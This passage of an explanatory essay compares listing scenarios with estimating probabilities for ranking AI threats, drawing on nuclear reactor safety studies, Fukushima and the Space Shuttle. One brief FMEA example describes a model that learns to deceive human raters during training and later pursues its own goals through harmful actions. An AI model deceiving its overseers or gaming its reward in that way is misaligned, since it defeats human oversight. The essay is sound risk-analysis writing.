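# Listing scenarios or estimating probabilities: two ways to decide which AI threats to work on

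## Two ways of ranking threats

Risk analysis is the study of what could go wrong in an activity, how likely that is, and how much harm would follow. Engineers developed many of its methods for missiles, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Intelligence agencies, emergency planners and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. They can think of more threats than they have the people or money to deal with, so they have to decide which ones to work on.

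Organizations use two broad methods to decide which AI threats to work on. Some describe scenarios, meaning chains of events that lead from a cause to a harm, and then work through the list. Others estimate how likely each harm is and how large it would be, and use those estimates to decide where to put their effort. Nearly all do a little of both, but time is limited, so a team that spends a year looking for new scenarios has less time to measure the ones it already has.

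### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a definition that shows how enumeration and estimation fit together. Aven (2010) could still describe it, nearly thirty years later, as a common perspective on risk. To ask what the risk of something is, Kaplan and Garrick argued, is to ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer takes the form of a table. Each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of rows, or triplets:

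R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the formula "probability times consequence". A 1-in-10 chance of losing 10 lives and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 lives both equal one expected death, yet few people would regard them as the same risk. They preferred to keep the full table of scenarios, probabilities and consequences, or to draw a curve from it showing the probability of at least a given level of damage.

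Listing scenarios fills the first column of the table. Estimating probabilities fills the second and usually puts a figure on the third. The two methods therefore fail differently. A list can omit the scenario that ends up doing the damage, and even a good list gives no reason to work on one entry before another. A probability can be wrong by a large factor without anyone noticing, and a scenario that nobody listed in effect gets a probability of zero. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticize current AI practice on both counts in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They argue that estimates give an incomplete picture of risk when they are not based on scenarios, and that scenarios cannot support real trade-offs without estimates. Everett and Dezfuli (2018) note in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that a calculation underestimates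 the risk if it treats the known causes of accidents as all the causes, and that in a new system the known causes may be a small fraction of the total.

A list of scenarios is useful even without probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a hole in the road around the corner, which poses less risk to a driver who knows about it.

Kaplan and Garrick addressed the problem of omissions because critics of the 1975 US reactor safety study had raised it. The critics said that there are infinitely many possible accidents, that any list is finite, and that the accidents to worry about are the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but replied that the analysis of every alternative to a reactor has the same gap, so the gap alone is not enough to decide whether to build one. They also proposed adding a row to the table, s₍N+1₎, for everything else. This residual category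 has a probability like any other row, and there is always some evidence about it, namely that no accident of that kind has happened yet, since any that had would have its own row.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how much a clean record should change an estimate. Suppose a type of plant has run for 1,000 plant-years without an unlisted accident. If such accidents happened once in 100 plant-years on average, the chance of this record would be about 1 in 22,000. At once in 1,000 plant-years the chance would be 37%, and at once in 100,000 it would be 99%. The record all but rules out frequent unlisted accidents, but it barely helps distinguish rare ones from very rare ones. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) makes a similar point about laboratory mice. If none of a hundred mice falls ill at a low dose, the experimenter knows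 that the true illness rate is not high, but does not know what it is. For a technology only a few years old, the number in the residual row will therefore depend mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

### How analysts look for scenarios

Kaplan called finding scenarios "part science and a large part art". He advised writing down a clear description of the activity going to plan, then treating each risk scenario as a departure from it. Hazard analysis is any structured search of this kind, with or without probabilities, and its methods differ mainly in where analysts look for departures.

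In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team divides a process into parts and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to each. For example, applying "none" to a coolant pipe gives "no coolant flow", and the team then asks what could cause that and what would happen as a result. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI started the practice in the 1960s. It now has an international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

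In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system component by component and records how each one can fail, why, and with what effect. In an AI example from Touzet and colleagues, the component is the training that uses human ratings to make a model behave well. The failure is that the model learns to deceive, the cause is that the training rewards outputs that trick the raters, and the effect is that the model later takes harmful actions in pursuit of its own goals. FMEA covers one failure at a time, so it misses accidents that need several failures together, as Thomas (2012) points out in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*.

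A fault tree shows which combinations of failures can cause an accident. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. The analyst starts from the accident and traces it back to its causes through AND and OR gates. In an early Bell example, a hot water tank ruptures if the relief valve fails to lift AND the heating fails to shut off. The heating fails to shut off if the temperature sensor OR the controller OR the gas valve fails. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that is enough to cause the accident, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The tank has three minimal cut sets, and the relief valve is in all of them, so an engineer can see that the relief valve deserves attention before anyone estimates a probability.

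An event tree works forward from a starting event, such as a loss of electrical power, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that begins with the release of a model able to write very convincing phishing messages. It branches on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defenses detect the attacks, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts put probabilities on fault trees and event trees and calculate how often accidents should occur.

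All of these methods look for something that breaks or deviates. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks instead for control actions that are unsafe when a person or a computer gives them, withholds them, mistimes them, or stops them too soon or too late. For example, a command to open a train's doors is unsafe between stations, and withholding it is unsafe when passengers need to escape a fire. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the need for the method with the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers knew that the sensors on the spacecraft's legs would give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software took the signals for a landing and shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface. No part had failed, so a search for failed parts would have found nothing. Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison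 STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, but this claim calls for some caution because both of them helped to develop STPA.

In scenario planning, planners write a few contrasting accounts of how the future might go and ask how well their plans would work in each, often without saying which is most likely. In red teaming, people or AI models play the adversary and try to make the system fail. Kaplan described the reasoning behind red teaming when he recommended a Russian engineering technique that replaces the question "What can go wrong?" with "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?"

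None of these methods gives users a way to tell when the list is long enough. Thomas gives the example of a real fault tree for an aircraft collision warning system. The analysts considered that the warning might never appear, or that the controller might dismiss it as a false alarm, but forgot that the controller might not notice it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 specialists and find no objective standard for a "sufficient" set of AI scenarios. They conclude that many current estimates of AI risk are best read as lower bounds. Such estimates are a poor basis for declaring a system safe, though they can still help someone compare safeguards.

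### Where the probabilities come from

Some probabilities are frequencies. If records show that a kind of pump failed 20 times in 1,000 years of combined use, an engineer can start by assuming a 2% chance that the next pump will fail in a given year. This method depends on having many comparable cases, and there are few in AI. Jackson and colleagues note that incident reports are selective and often leave out what the AI system contributed.

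Other probabilities come from models. An analyst who has no record of the whole accident may have records of its parts, and can combine them through a fault tree or event tree. The result depends heavily on whether the parts fail independently. If two safeguards each fail one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If a single cause disables both, the figure may be as high as one in 100. Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models assume independence, although a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. A model can also leave out the mechanism that matters, in which case a very low estimate is not reassuring. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two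 batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

When records and models run out, analysts can turn to expert judgment. In expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining it, a facilitator trains specialists to express their beliefs as numbers, collects their estimates separately, shows them each other's reasons and lets them revise. Kaplan and Garrick explained what such a number means with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. People who give a probability of 0.632 are as confident as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. An estimate with a clear meaning can still be inaccurate, and Thomas cites research in which experts were nearly always overconfident and differed widely from one another.

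These sources rely on a distinction between randomness and ignorance, which specialists call aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. A sensible person might give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss of either a coin known to be fair or a bent coin that nobody has tossed. Over 10,000 tosses, though, the share of heads will be very close to half for the fair coin, while for the bent coin it could be 20% or 80%. More tosses will reduce the ignorance about the bent coin, but no amount of data will make a single toss of the fair coin predictable. Kaplan and Garrick handled this distinction by replacing the single probability of each scenario with a curve that shows how likely each possible frequency is.

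The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides the uncertainty in a risk assessment into parameter, model, and completeness uncertainty. Only parameter uncertainty is easy to express as a range around a number. The battery maker's problem was at least partly with its model, and the critics of the reactor study complained about completeness.

Thomas doubts that expressing ignorance as a probability is useful. A software requirement is either flawed or sound, so a 5% chance that it is flawed only means that the engineers have not finished checking. In Thomas's view, they would do better to look for the flaw. Kaplan and Garrick held nearly the opposite view, that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Thomas's advice seems right for a team that can inspect everything, but a team that can inspect only a tenth of its requirements has to choose which tenth,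 and any choice implies some view of where the flaws are likely to be.

### A worked example

Suppose an organization has one team available for one year and three threats on its list. The harms are in arbitrary units, and all the numbers are invented.

| Threat | Probability per year | Harm if it happens | Expected loss per year | Share of risk the team can remove | Loss averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
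| A | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| B | 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| C | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 | 80% | 4 |

Expected loss is probability multiplied by harm. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an online textbook, calculates it this way, in euros per year. Loss averted is the part of the expected loss that the team's work would remove. The order of priority depends on the column: it is A, B, C by probability; B, A, C by expected loss; and B, C, A by loss averted. Threat A is the most likely and has twice the expected loss of C, but a year's work on A would avert only a quarter as much loss as a year's work on C.

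Loss averted is the right column for deciding where to send the team. Engineers reached this view early. Lambert (1975), in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, ranked the events in a fault tree by how much an improvement to each would help the whole system, a measure he called the upgrading function. Kaplan and Garrick reasoned the same way when they remarked that money for a safer design might reduce risk more if spent on automobile safety or drinking water.

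If the organization had the list but no numbers, it might divide the year equally among the threats. If results are proportional to time spent, it would then avert a loss of about 3.7, compared with 6 if it spent the whole year on B. Having the numbers would therefore let it avert about 2.3 more, provided they are right.

Suppose the estimated probability of C is wrong by a factor of ten. If the true probability is 0.01%, work on C averts 0.4 and C ranks last. If it is 1%, work on C averts 40 and C ranks far above the others. A much smaller error would also change the ranking, since C overtakes B once its probability passes 0.15%. Errors of this size are hardest to rule out for rare threats.

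The team can act without knowing which value is correct, but it has to take its uncertainty into account. If it considers 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally likely, the average is 0.37%. At that probability, work on C averts about 15, so C moves to the top. Using only the middle value would have kept the team on B. An error common to all three threats would matter less. Doubling every probability doesn't change the order, which is why Jackson and colleagues think risk models can disagree widely about total damage and still be useful if they agree about which safeguards are best.

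Finally, suppose there is a threat D that nobody has listed, with an expected loss of 15, which is larger than that of any threat except B. The team does no work on D, and the organization believes its total expected loss is 35 when it is really 50. If the team could have removed more than 40% of D's expected loss, working on D would have been the best use of the year on the original figures. Estimating the probabilities of A, B and C more carefully would not have revealed D. Adding a residual category with an expected loss of 15 would have corrected the total, but the team still would not have known what D was. At most, the category would have been a reason to take general precautions, such as backups and emergency plans, or to spend part of the year looking for more scenarios.

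The example gives the true numbers and the missing threat. In real cases, people learn them only afterwards, if at all, and three questions help to recover them. Was the decisive scenario on the list? Was its probability about right? Did the list or the probability change what anyone did? The second question is usually the hardest to answer, because one accident does not refute an estimate of 1%. Refuting it requires a long record of estimates, or a very small estimate followed quickly by the event, as happened with the batteries.

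## Nuclear reactors: the 1975 safety study, Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nuclear engineers first worked from a short list of accidents, then moved to estimating probabilities in the 1970s. Reactors have since run long enough to test both approaches.

### The worst credible accident

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat. If the cooling water drains away and the emergency pumps fail, the core, which holds the fuel, overheats and melts. Until the 1970s, American designers guarded against this without calculating how likely it was. They picked a few severe but believable accidents, called design basis accidents, and showed that the plant could withstand them with a wide margin. The best known was a sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes. The designers also relied on several independent barriers, ending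 with a strong containment building around the reactor.

This approach did not address what would happen if the safeguards failed too. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the AEC's failed attempts to show that an accident like this was very unlikely. In the mid-1960s, one contractor could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate of the chance, based partly on judgment, was between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless. A few years later, General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than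 one in 400 trillion, while independent experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

In 1966, reviewers realized that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could no longer argue that this last barrier would always hold, so it had to argue that a meltdown was improbable. General Electric pointed out that the design basis accidents left out small mishaps that could become serious. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of accident probabilities. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

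### How the study calculated the risk

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work in 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study* that year. The study, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, was the first large probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a reactor. The analysts studied two plants in detail, a pressurized-water reactor at Surry in Virginia and a boiling-water reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to the 100 reactors they expected the United States to have by about 1980.

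The 1975 safety study first listed the events that could start an accident. These were mainly leaks of cooling water, sorted by size, and transients, which are disturbances that require the reactor to shut down. A typical reactor had about ten transients a year.

The analysts drew an event tree for each starting event. In a simplified example from the study, a large pipe breaks and four things can then work or fail: the electricity supply, the emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment itself. That gives 16 possible paths. But nothing else can work if the electricity fails, so the analysts could delete the branches where the electricity fails and something else works. Removing such physically impossible paths eliminates about half of the tree. In the whole study, they reduced some 130,000 conceivable sequences to about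 650 for the pressurized-water plant. They then grouped sequences that would release similar amounts of radioactivity and dropped those too rare to affect the total, which left 78.

Each branch of an event tree needs a probability, but most safety systems had no record of complete failures, so the analysts used fault trees to calculate the probabilities from those of smaller failures. Safety equipment needs alternating current to run and direct current to control it, so it loses power if either fails. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about two in 1,000. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. The analysts kept breaking failures down until they reached events with usable records, such as a stuck valve or a maintenance mistake. Many of these records came from coal-fired and chemical plants, because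 nuclear plants had accumulated only a few hundred reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

The last step was to multiply the probabilities along each path. One sequence at Surry shows how this worked:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.2 per year |
| The backup system that feeds water to the steam generators also fails | 0.00015 |
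| Nobody restores grid power within about an hour | 0.2 |
| **Core melt by this path** | **0.000006 per year** |

The result is about one core melt in 170,000 years. The second number shows why a fault tree has to account for earlier failures in its event tree. With grid power available, the backup water system had a 0.00004 chance of failing. Without grid power, the chance was nearly four times as high, because some of the system's pumps then depended on diesel generators, one of which Surry shared between two reactors. An analyst who treated the loss of grid power and the failure of the backup water system as independent would have underestimated the risk by the same factor.

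The analysts then worked out how each type of core melt would affect the containment building. In about half of the cases in this example, power would return soon enough for the containment's safety systems to help. The analysts combined the resulting radioactive releases with data on weather and population.

### Small leaks and check valves

The study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of about one in 3,300. According to Wellock, the AEC had approved the work in the belief that it would confirm a familiar figure of one in a million. The ranking of causes was just as unexpected. These are the figures for leaks at Surry:

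| Size of hole | Leaks per million reactor-years | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | 100 | 3 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 300 | 6 |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1,000 | 20 |

Large breaks, which designers had concentrated on, accounted for about a twentieth of Surry's estimated total of 60 core melts per million reactor-years. Small leaks were ten times as common, and they required a different set of high-pressure pumps that were hardly more reliable than the pumps for large breaks. Emergency cooling failed in roughly 2% or 3% of cases whatever the size of the leak, so the most common leaks caused the most meltdowns. At Peach Bottom, transients caused nearly all of the estimated core melts. Human error mattered at both plants, and it accounted for a large part of the chance that emergency cooling would stop when operators had to switch it to a different source of water.

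One of the study's findings was both new and easy to act on. At Surry, two one-way valves in a row separated the reactor's high-pressure water from a low-pressure cooling system. If the first valve stuck open, nobody would know. If the second then broke, the high-pressure water would burst the low-pressure pipes, drain the reactor and carry radioactivity past the containment building. This sequence dominated the risk of a large release, and the study calculated that testing the valves every month would make it about 20 times less likely. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it. A list without probabilities might have included the valves, but it would not have shown that they should be dealt with before thousands of other parts.

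The study was weakest where the analysts had little data and relied on judgment. They had considered a serious electrical fire improbable, but in March 1975 a fire burned through the control cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. From this fire, they estimated that fires might add about 20% to the risk of a core melt, which they concluded was within their margin of error. They left out sabotage because they had no convincing way to estimate its probability. They noted that designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest expected waves, and called the remaining risk negligible.

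### The Lewis review

The study's executive summary described 100 reactors as about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people. Critics attacked the comparison and the calculations, and Congress pressed the NRC for an independent review. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the method was sound but that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study had not dealt well with single causes that disable several systems at once. On the other hand, the analysts had often made cautious assumptions and had not allowed for operators improvising a way out of trouble, as they had at Browns Ferry.

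Lewis and colleagues also accepted that nobody can prove an event tree or fault tree complete. In practice, they wrote, analysts must show with reasonable assurance that what they left out is small. They did not think the study had done this for fires, earthquakes or accidents that people start.

The power industry responded with *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc. It argued that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high, but it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so the two sides agreed on the main criticism.

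In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its staff could still use PRA to compare the importance of different accidents or designs, but could use it to state the absolute probability of a system's failure only if they had adequate data. This distinction between relative and absolute use has been the standard defense of PRA ever since.

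In a complaint that received less attention, Lewis and colleagues observed that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's finding that small leaks, transients and human error were important. They submitted their review in September 1978.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. This was an ordinary disturbance, and the reactor shut down as it should have. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but stuck open, draining cooling water from the reactor as a small pipe break would. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut them back because they concluded from another instrument that the system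 held too much water. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak, and engineers later found that about half of the core had melted.

A transient, a small leak and human error combined to cause the Three Mile Island accident. The containment building held and little radioactivity escaped, which supported the 1975 study's finding that a melted core need not be a public catastrophe. The study estimated one small leak per 1,000 reactor-years, and US plants had run for roughly 400. On its figures, the chance of at least one small leak in that time was about one in three, while the chance of a core melt was only about 2%.

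The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), in *The Need for Change*, blamed the industry's focus on equipment and on large breaks. A large break develops so fast that only automatic systems can respond. A small leak develops slowly, which gives people time to help or to make matters worse, and the operators at Three Mile Island had not been trained to recognize the one they faced. A similar incident had occurred in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open, and operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and the core was unharmed. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues about the mistake, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

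The accident also exposed a gap in the fault trees. The study counted people mainly as a source of slips, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position or failing to switch a pump over in time. At Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what was happening and turned down equipment that was working. The probability of such a mistake is hard to estimate because it depends on what the instruments show and what the operators believe. Lewis and colleagues had treated human adaptability as a reason to think the risk was lower than calculated, but adaptability can also raise the risk.

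The study's ranking was available from 1975, and an official review criticized the NRC in 1978 for neglecting it. Regulators applied the study's findings widely only after the Three Mile Island accident. PRA then became a routine part of nuclear regulation, and NASA turned to it after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### Fukushima

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, originally allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 meters, based on the waves that reached that coast after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 meters in 2002 and 6.1 meters in 2009. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 meters above sea level. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a wave of about 14 or 15 meters flooded the diesel generators and electrical equipment. The three reactors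 that had been running melted down.

TEPCO had already calculated a wave of this size. In 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's northeastern coast, with a probability of about 20% in 30 years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers took the model of an earthquake that had struck farther north in 1896, moved it to the sea off Fukushima, and obtained a wave of up to 15.7 meters. The real earthquake was much larger than the one they had assumed, but the wave height was about right, so the scenario was accurate enough for protecting the plant.

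TEPCO's engineers had also used the probabilistic method, in a paper for a 2006 conference that combined different expert assumptions about earthquakes into a curve showing how often waves of each height would reach a site in Fukushima. Reuters reported in 2011 that, on the most conservative assumptions, the paper implied a roughly 10% chance in 50 years that a tsunami would test or exceed the plant's defenses. That is about one in 500 per year, or 40 times the reactor study's figure for a core melt from all causes. A wave slightly above the design height would have threatened the seawater pumps that carried away the plant's heat, but it would not have reached the main buildings. The estimate was still high enough to justify a closer look.

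Neither result led TEPCO to protect the plant in time. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations (2012) found that the managers who received the 15.7-meter figure in 2008 thought it rested on a hypothetical assumption and did not believe such a wave would come. A seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years. The managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter and took no protective measures in the meantime. TEPCO reported the figure to the regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. The company treated the probability curve as a trial of a method still under development. The PRAs it had completed for the plant covered equipment failures inside the plant but not tsunamis.

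The parliamentary inquiry (Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, 2012) was harsher. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that the regulator had not made the company act. Regulators had also told operators they did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power, because the probability was small. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the company and its regulators.

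The Reactor Safety Study had ranked a loss of all power, the subject of the Surry sequence worked out above, among the important accident scenarios 36 years earlier. It had also warned that boiling-water reactors like Peach Bottom, which is of the same general type as those at Fukushima, had small containment buildings that would probably fail under pressure after a meltdown. The study anticipated how the accident would develop but was wrong to dismiss the wave that could start it.

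A seawall begun at Fukushima in 2008 would probably not have been ready by the 2011 tsunami, but cheaper measures might have been enough. One air-cooled diesel generator there stood above the water and kept working, which saved reactors 5 and 6. At the Tokai plant, farther south, the owner had raised a wall from 4.9 to 6.1 meters after the local government published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The wave there reached about 5.4 meters. Water came through an unfinished section and flooded one of three seawater pumps, but the other two kept the generators running. Tokai's owner had no better estimate of the probability of a large tsunami than TEPCO did, but its wall cost much less than a seawall at Fukushima would have.

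The government committee concluded that when the possible damage is enormous, authorities should prepare for a disaster however unlikely it seems. This is a case for working from scenarios, and following the advice would have helped at Fukushima. But it is hard to follow as a general rule, because there are many enormous but unlikely disasters and each precaution costs money. The advice is most useful for cheap precautions that protect against many scenarios at once, such as a spare generator on a hill.

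### Testing the numbers

The world's commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, about one core should have melted. Five cores have melted, in three major accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (in 1986) and Fukushima. That is one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 or so.

If the study's rate were correct for all of these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. The central estimate therefore looks too low, probably by a factor of three to five, but the observed rate is still within the study's upper bound of one in 3,300. The comparison depends heavily on which accidents are counted. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design unlike any in the study. Without it, there have been two accidents, and the study's rate predicts slightly less than one, a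 difference that could easily be due to chance. Including partial melting in early and experimental reactors would raise the count. The study's estimate was respectable for one made in 1975 with almost no direct data, and far better than one in 400 trillion.

Later, more optimistic PRAs are less accurate. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, compared the accident frequencies that the industry calculates for its reactors with the historical record and found, with high confidence, that the calculated frequencies are too low. The comparison assumes that old and new reactors are similar enough to pool, though Raju reports that the conclusion holds under reasonable allowances for differences in safety over time and between regions.

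The historical record tests only the average over many plants, not how much a single assessment depends on who carries it out. The European ASSURANCE project tested this by having seven experienced teams separately assess the same ammonia storage facility. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams' frequency estimates for the same accident differed by orders of magnitude, and that their estimates of the consequences also differed widely. The teams that used probabilities still largely agreed on which accidents mattered most, but teams that ranked accidents by their consequences alone could reach completely different conclusions.

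This is the best direct evidence for the defense that PRA ranks risks better than it measures them. The arithmetic also gives some support. In *Can We Trust PSA?*, Epstein and Rauzy recalculated all 181 accident sequences in a large nuclear model exactly, without the shortcuts that standard software uses. One shortcut is to discard very improbable combinations of failures. If a program keeps a thousand combinations with a probability of one in a billion each, and discards a million that are 100 times less likely, it underestimates the total by a factor of about ten. Epstein and Rauzy found that the standard method gave wrong frequencies in a significant proportion of cases. It also ranked some components wrongly, though this was less serious.

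Teams that agree on a ranking can still be wrong, since they may share the same data and blind spots. The nuclear cases suggest that rankings are trustworthy when the evidence for each item is of a similar kind. The reactor study used similar records for pipes, pumps and valves to compare leaks of different sizes, and that ranking held up well. It had much weaker evidence for comparing leaks with fires and tsunamis, and there it got the ranking wrong. The study had called tsunamis negligible for coastal plants in general, but they turned out to be the most important risk at Fukushima. PRA also assumes that analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues, who take the reactor study as an inspiration for AI, consider this assumption a poor fit for AI systems.

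Some decisions require an absolute probability, not just a ranking. Surry's engineers could decide to test two valves from a ranking alone, because the test cost little. TEPCO's managers had to decide whether a 15-meter wave was likely enough to justify years of work and tens of billions of yen. Knowing that tsunamis ranked above pipe breaks would not have settled that, and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is least reliable for the kind of estimate they needed.

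## The Space Shuttle: a long list without probabilities

The nuclear industry added probabilities to its list of accidents in the 1970s, but NASA, the US space agency, managed the safety of the Space Shuttle mainly with a list. It had tried estimating probabilities in the 1960s and given up. The Shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Two of those missions, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003, each ended with the deaths of all seven crew members.

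### Why NASA stopped calculating

During the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the moon, a NASA risk assessment put the chance of success below 5%. Harry Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA's administrator thought such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the risk analysis.

The estimate was far too pessimistic. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded, and no Apollo crew died in space. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, blame the practice of choosing a cautious failure rate for every subsystem. The errors compound when the rates are combined. Suppose a mission needs 100 systems to work and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. All of them will work about 90% of the time. An analyst who cautiously assumes a 3% chance of failure for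 each will calculate a success rate of just under 5%.

NASA dropped the method instead of correcting the inputs. Two decades later, the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that NASA was still reluctant to use the method and had too few statisticians. Jones considers the decision to drop it the fundamental cause of the Challenger accident. Without an estimate of the risk, designers put the crew beside the fuel tank rather than above it and left out an escape system. But Jones also describes strong political pressure to make launches cheap, and a high risk estimate might not have outweighed that pressure.

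### How the Critical Items List worked

NASA relied instead on FMEA. Contractors graded each part of the Shuttle's hardware by the worst effect its failure could have. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and Criticality 1R if its failure could do so only when a backup failed too. Criticality 2 and 2R were the equivalent grades for loss of the mission. Parts in these four categories went on the Critical Items List.

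NASA required the Shuttle's systems to be able to survive a failure. A Criticality 1 part broke this rule by definition, so engineers had to redesign it or request a waiver. The request included a "retention rationale", an argument for flying the part as it was, based on its design, tests, inspections and history. The engineers who had developed the part usually wrote the rationale. The request then went through a series of review boards, the last at NASA headquarters. The National Research Council could find no consistent standard for accepting rationales, and thought that many were biased toward showing that the design was safe.

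By January 1986 the top two categories contained 2,369 items. The list was also incomplete, because the analysis left out software, human error and the Shuttle's main structure.

### The seal on the list

The Shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters built from segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. On January 28, 1986, hot gas leaked through one of these joints, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch.

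The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the problem to a test in 1977. Designers had expected pressure inside the booster to close the joint more tightly, but it pulled the joint slightly open. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, warned of catastrophic leaks. The joint went on the list in November 1980 as Criticality 1R, although, according to the entry, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure passed 40% of its maximum. In December 1982 Marshall moved the joint to Criticality 1. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as "Loss of mission, vehicle and crew".

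NASA approved a waiver in March 1983, a week before the Shuttle's sixth flight. The official who signed it told the commission that people in the program had considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had".

In the first nine flights, inspectors found damage to an O-ring in only one of these joints, but from the tenth flight on, more than half of the missions had erosion of the rings or gas leaking past them. The change coincided with an increase in the air pressure used in a leak test, which blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. Nobody analyzed the trend. The rationale for the waiver still dated from December 1982, and even then it had omitted the erosion found after the second flight. The Rogers Commission found that most of the paperwork still listed the joint as 1R, which may have led some managers to think they had a working backup. In 1985, after severe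 erosion in another type of booster joint, Marshall placed a formal constraint on the next six launches, but all six went ahead.

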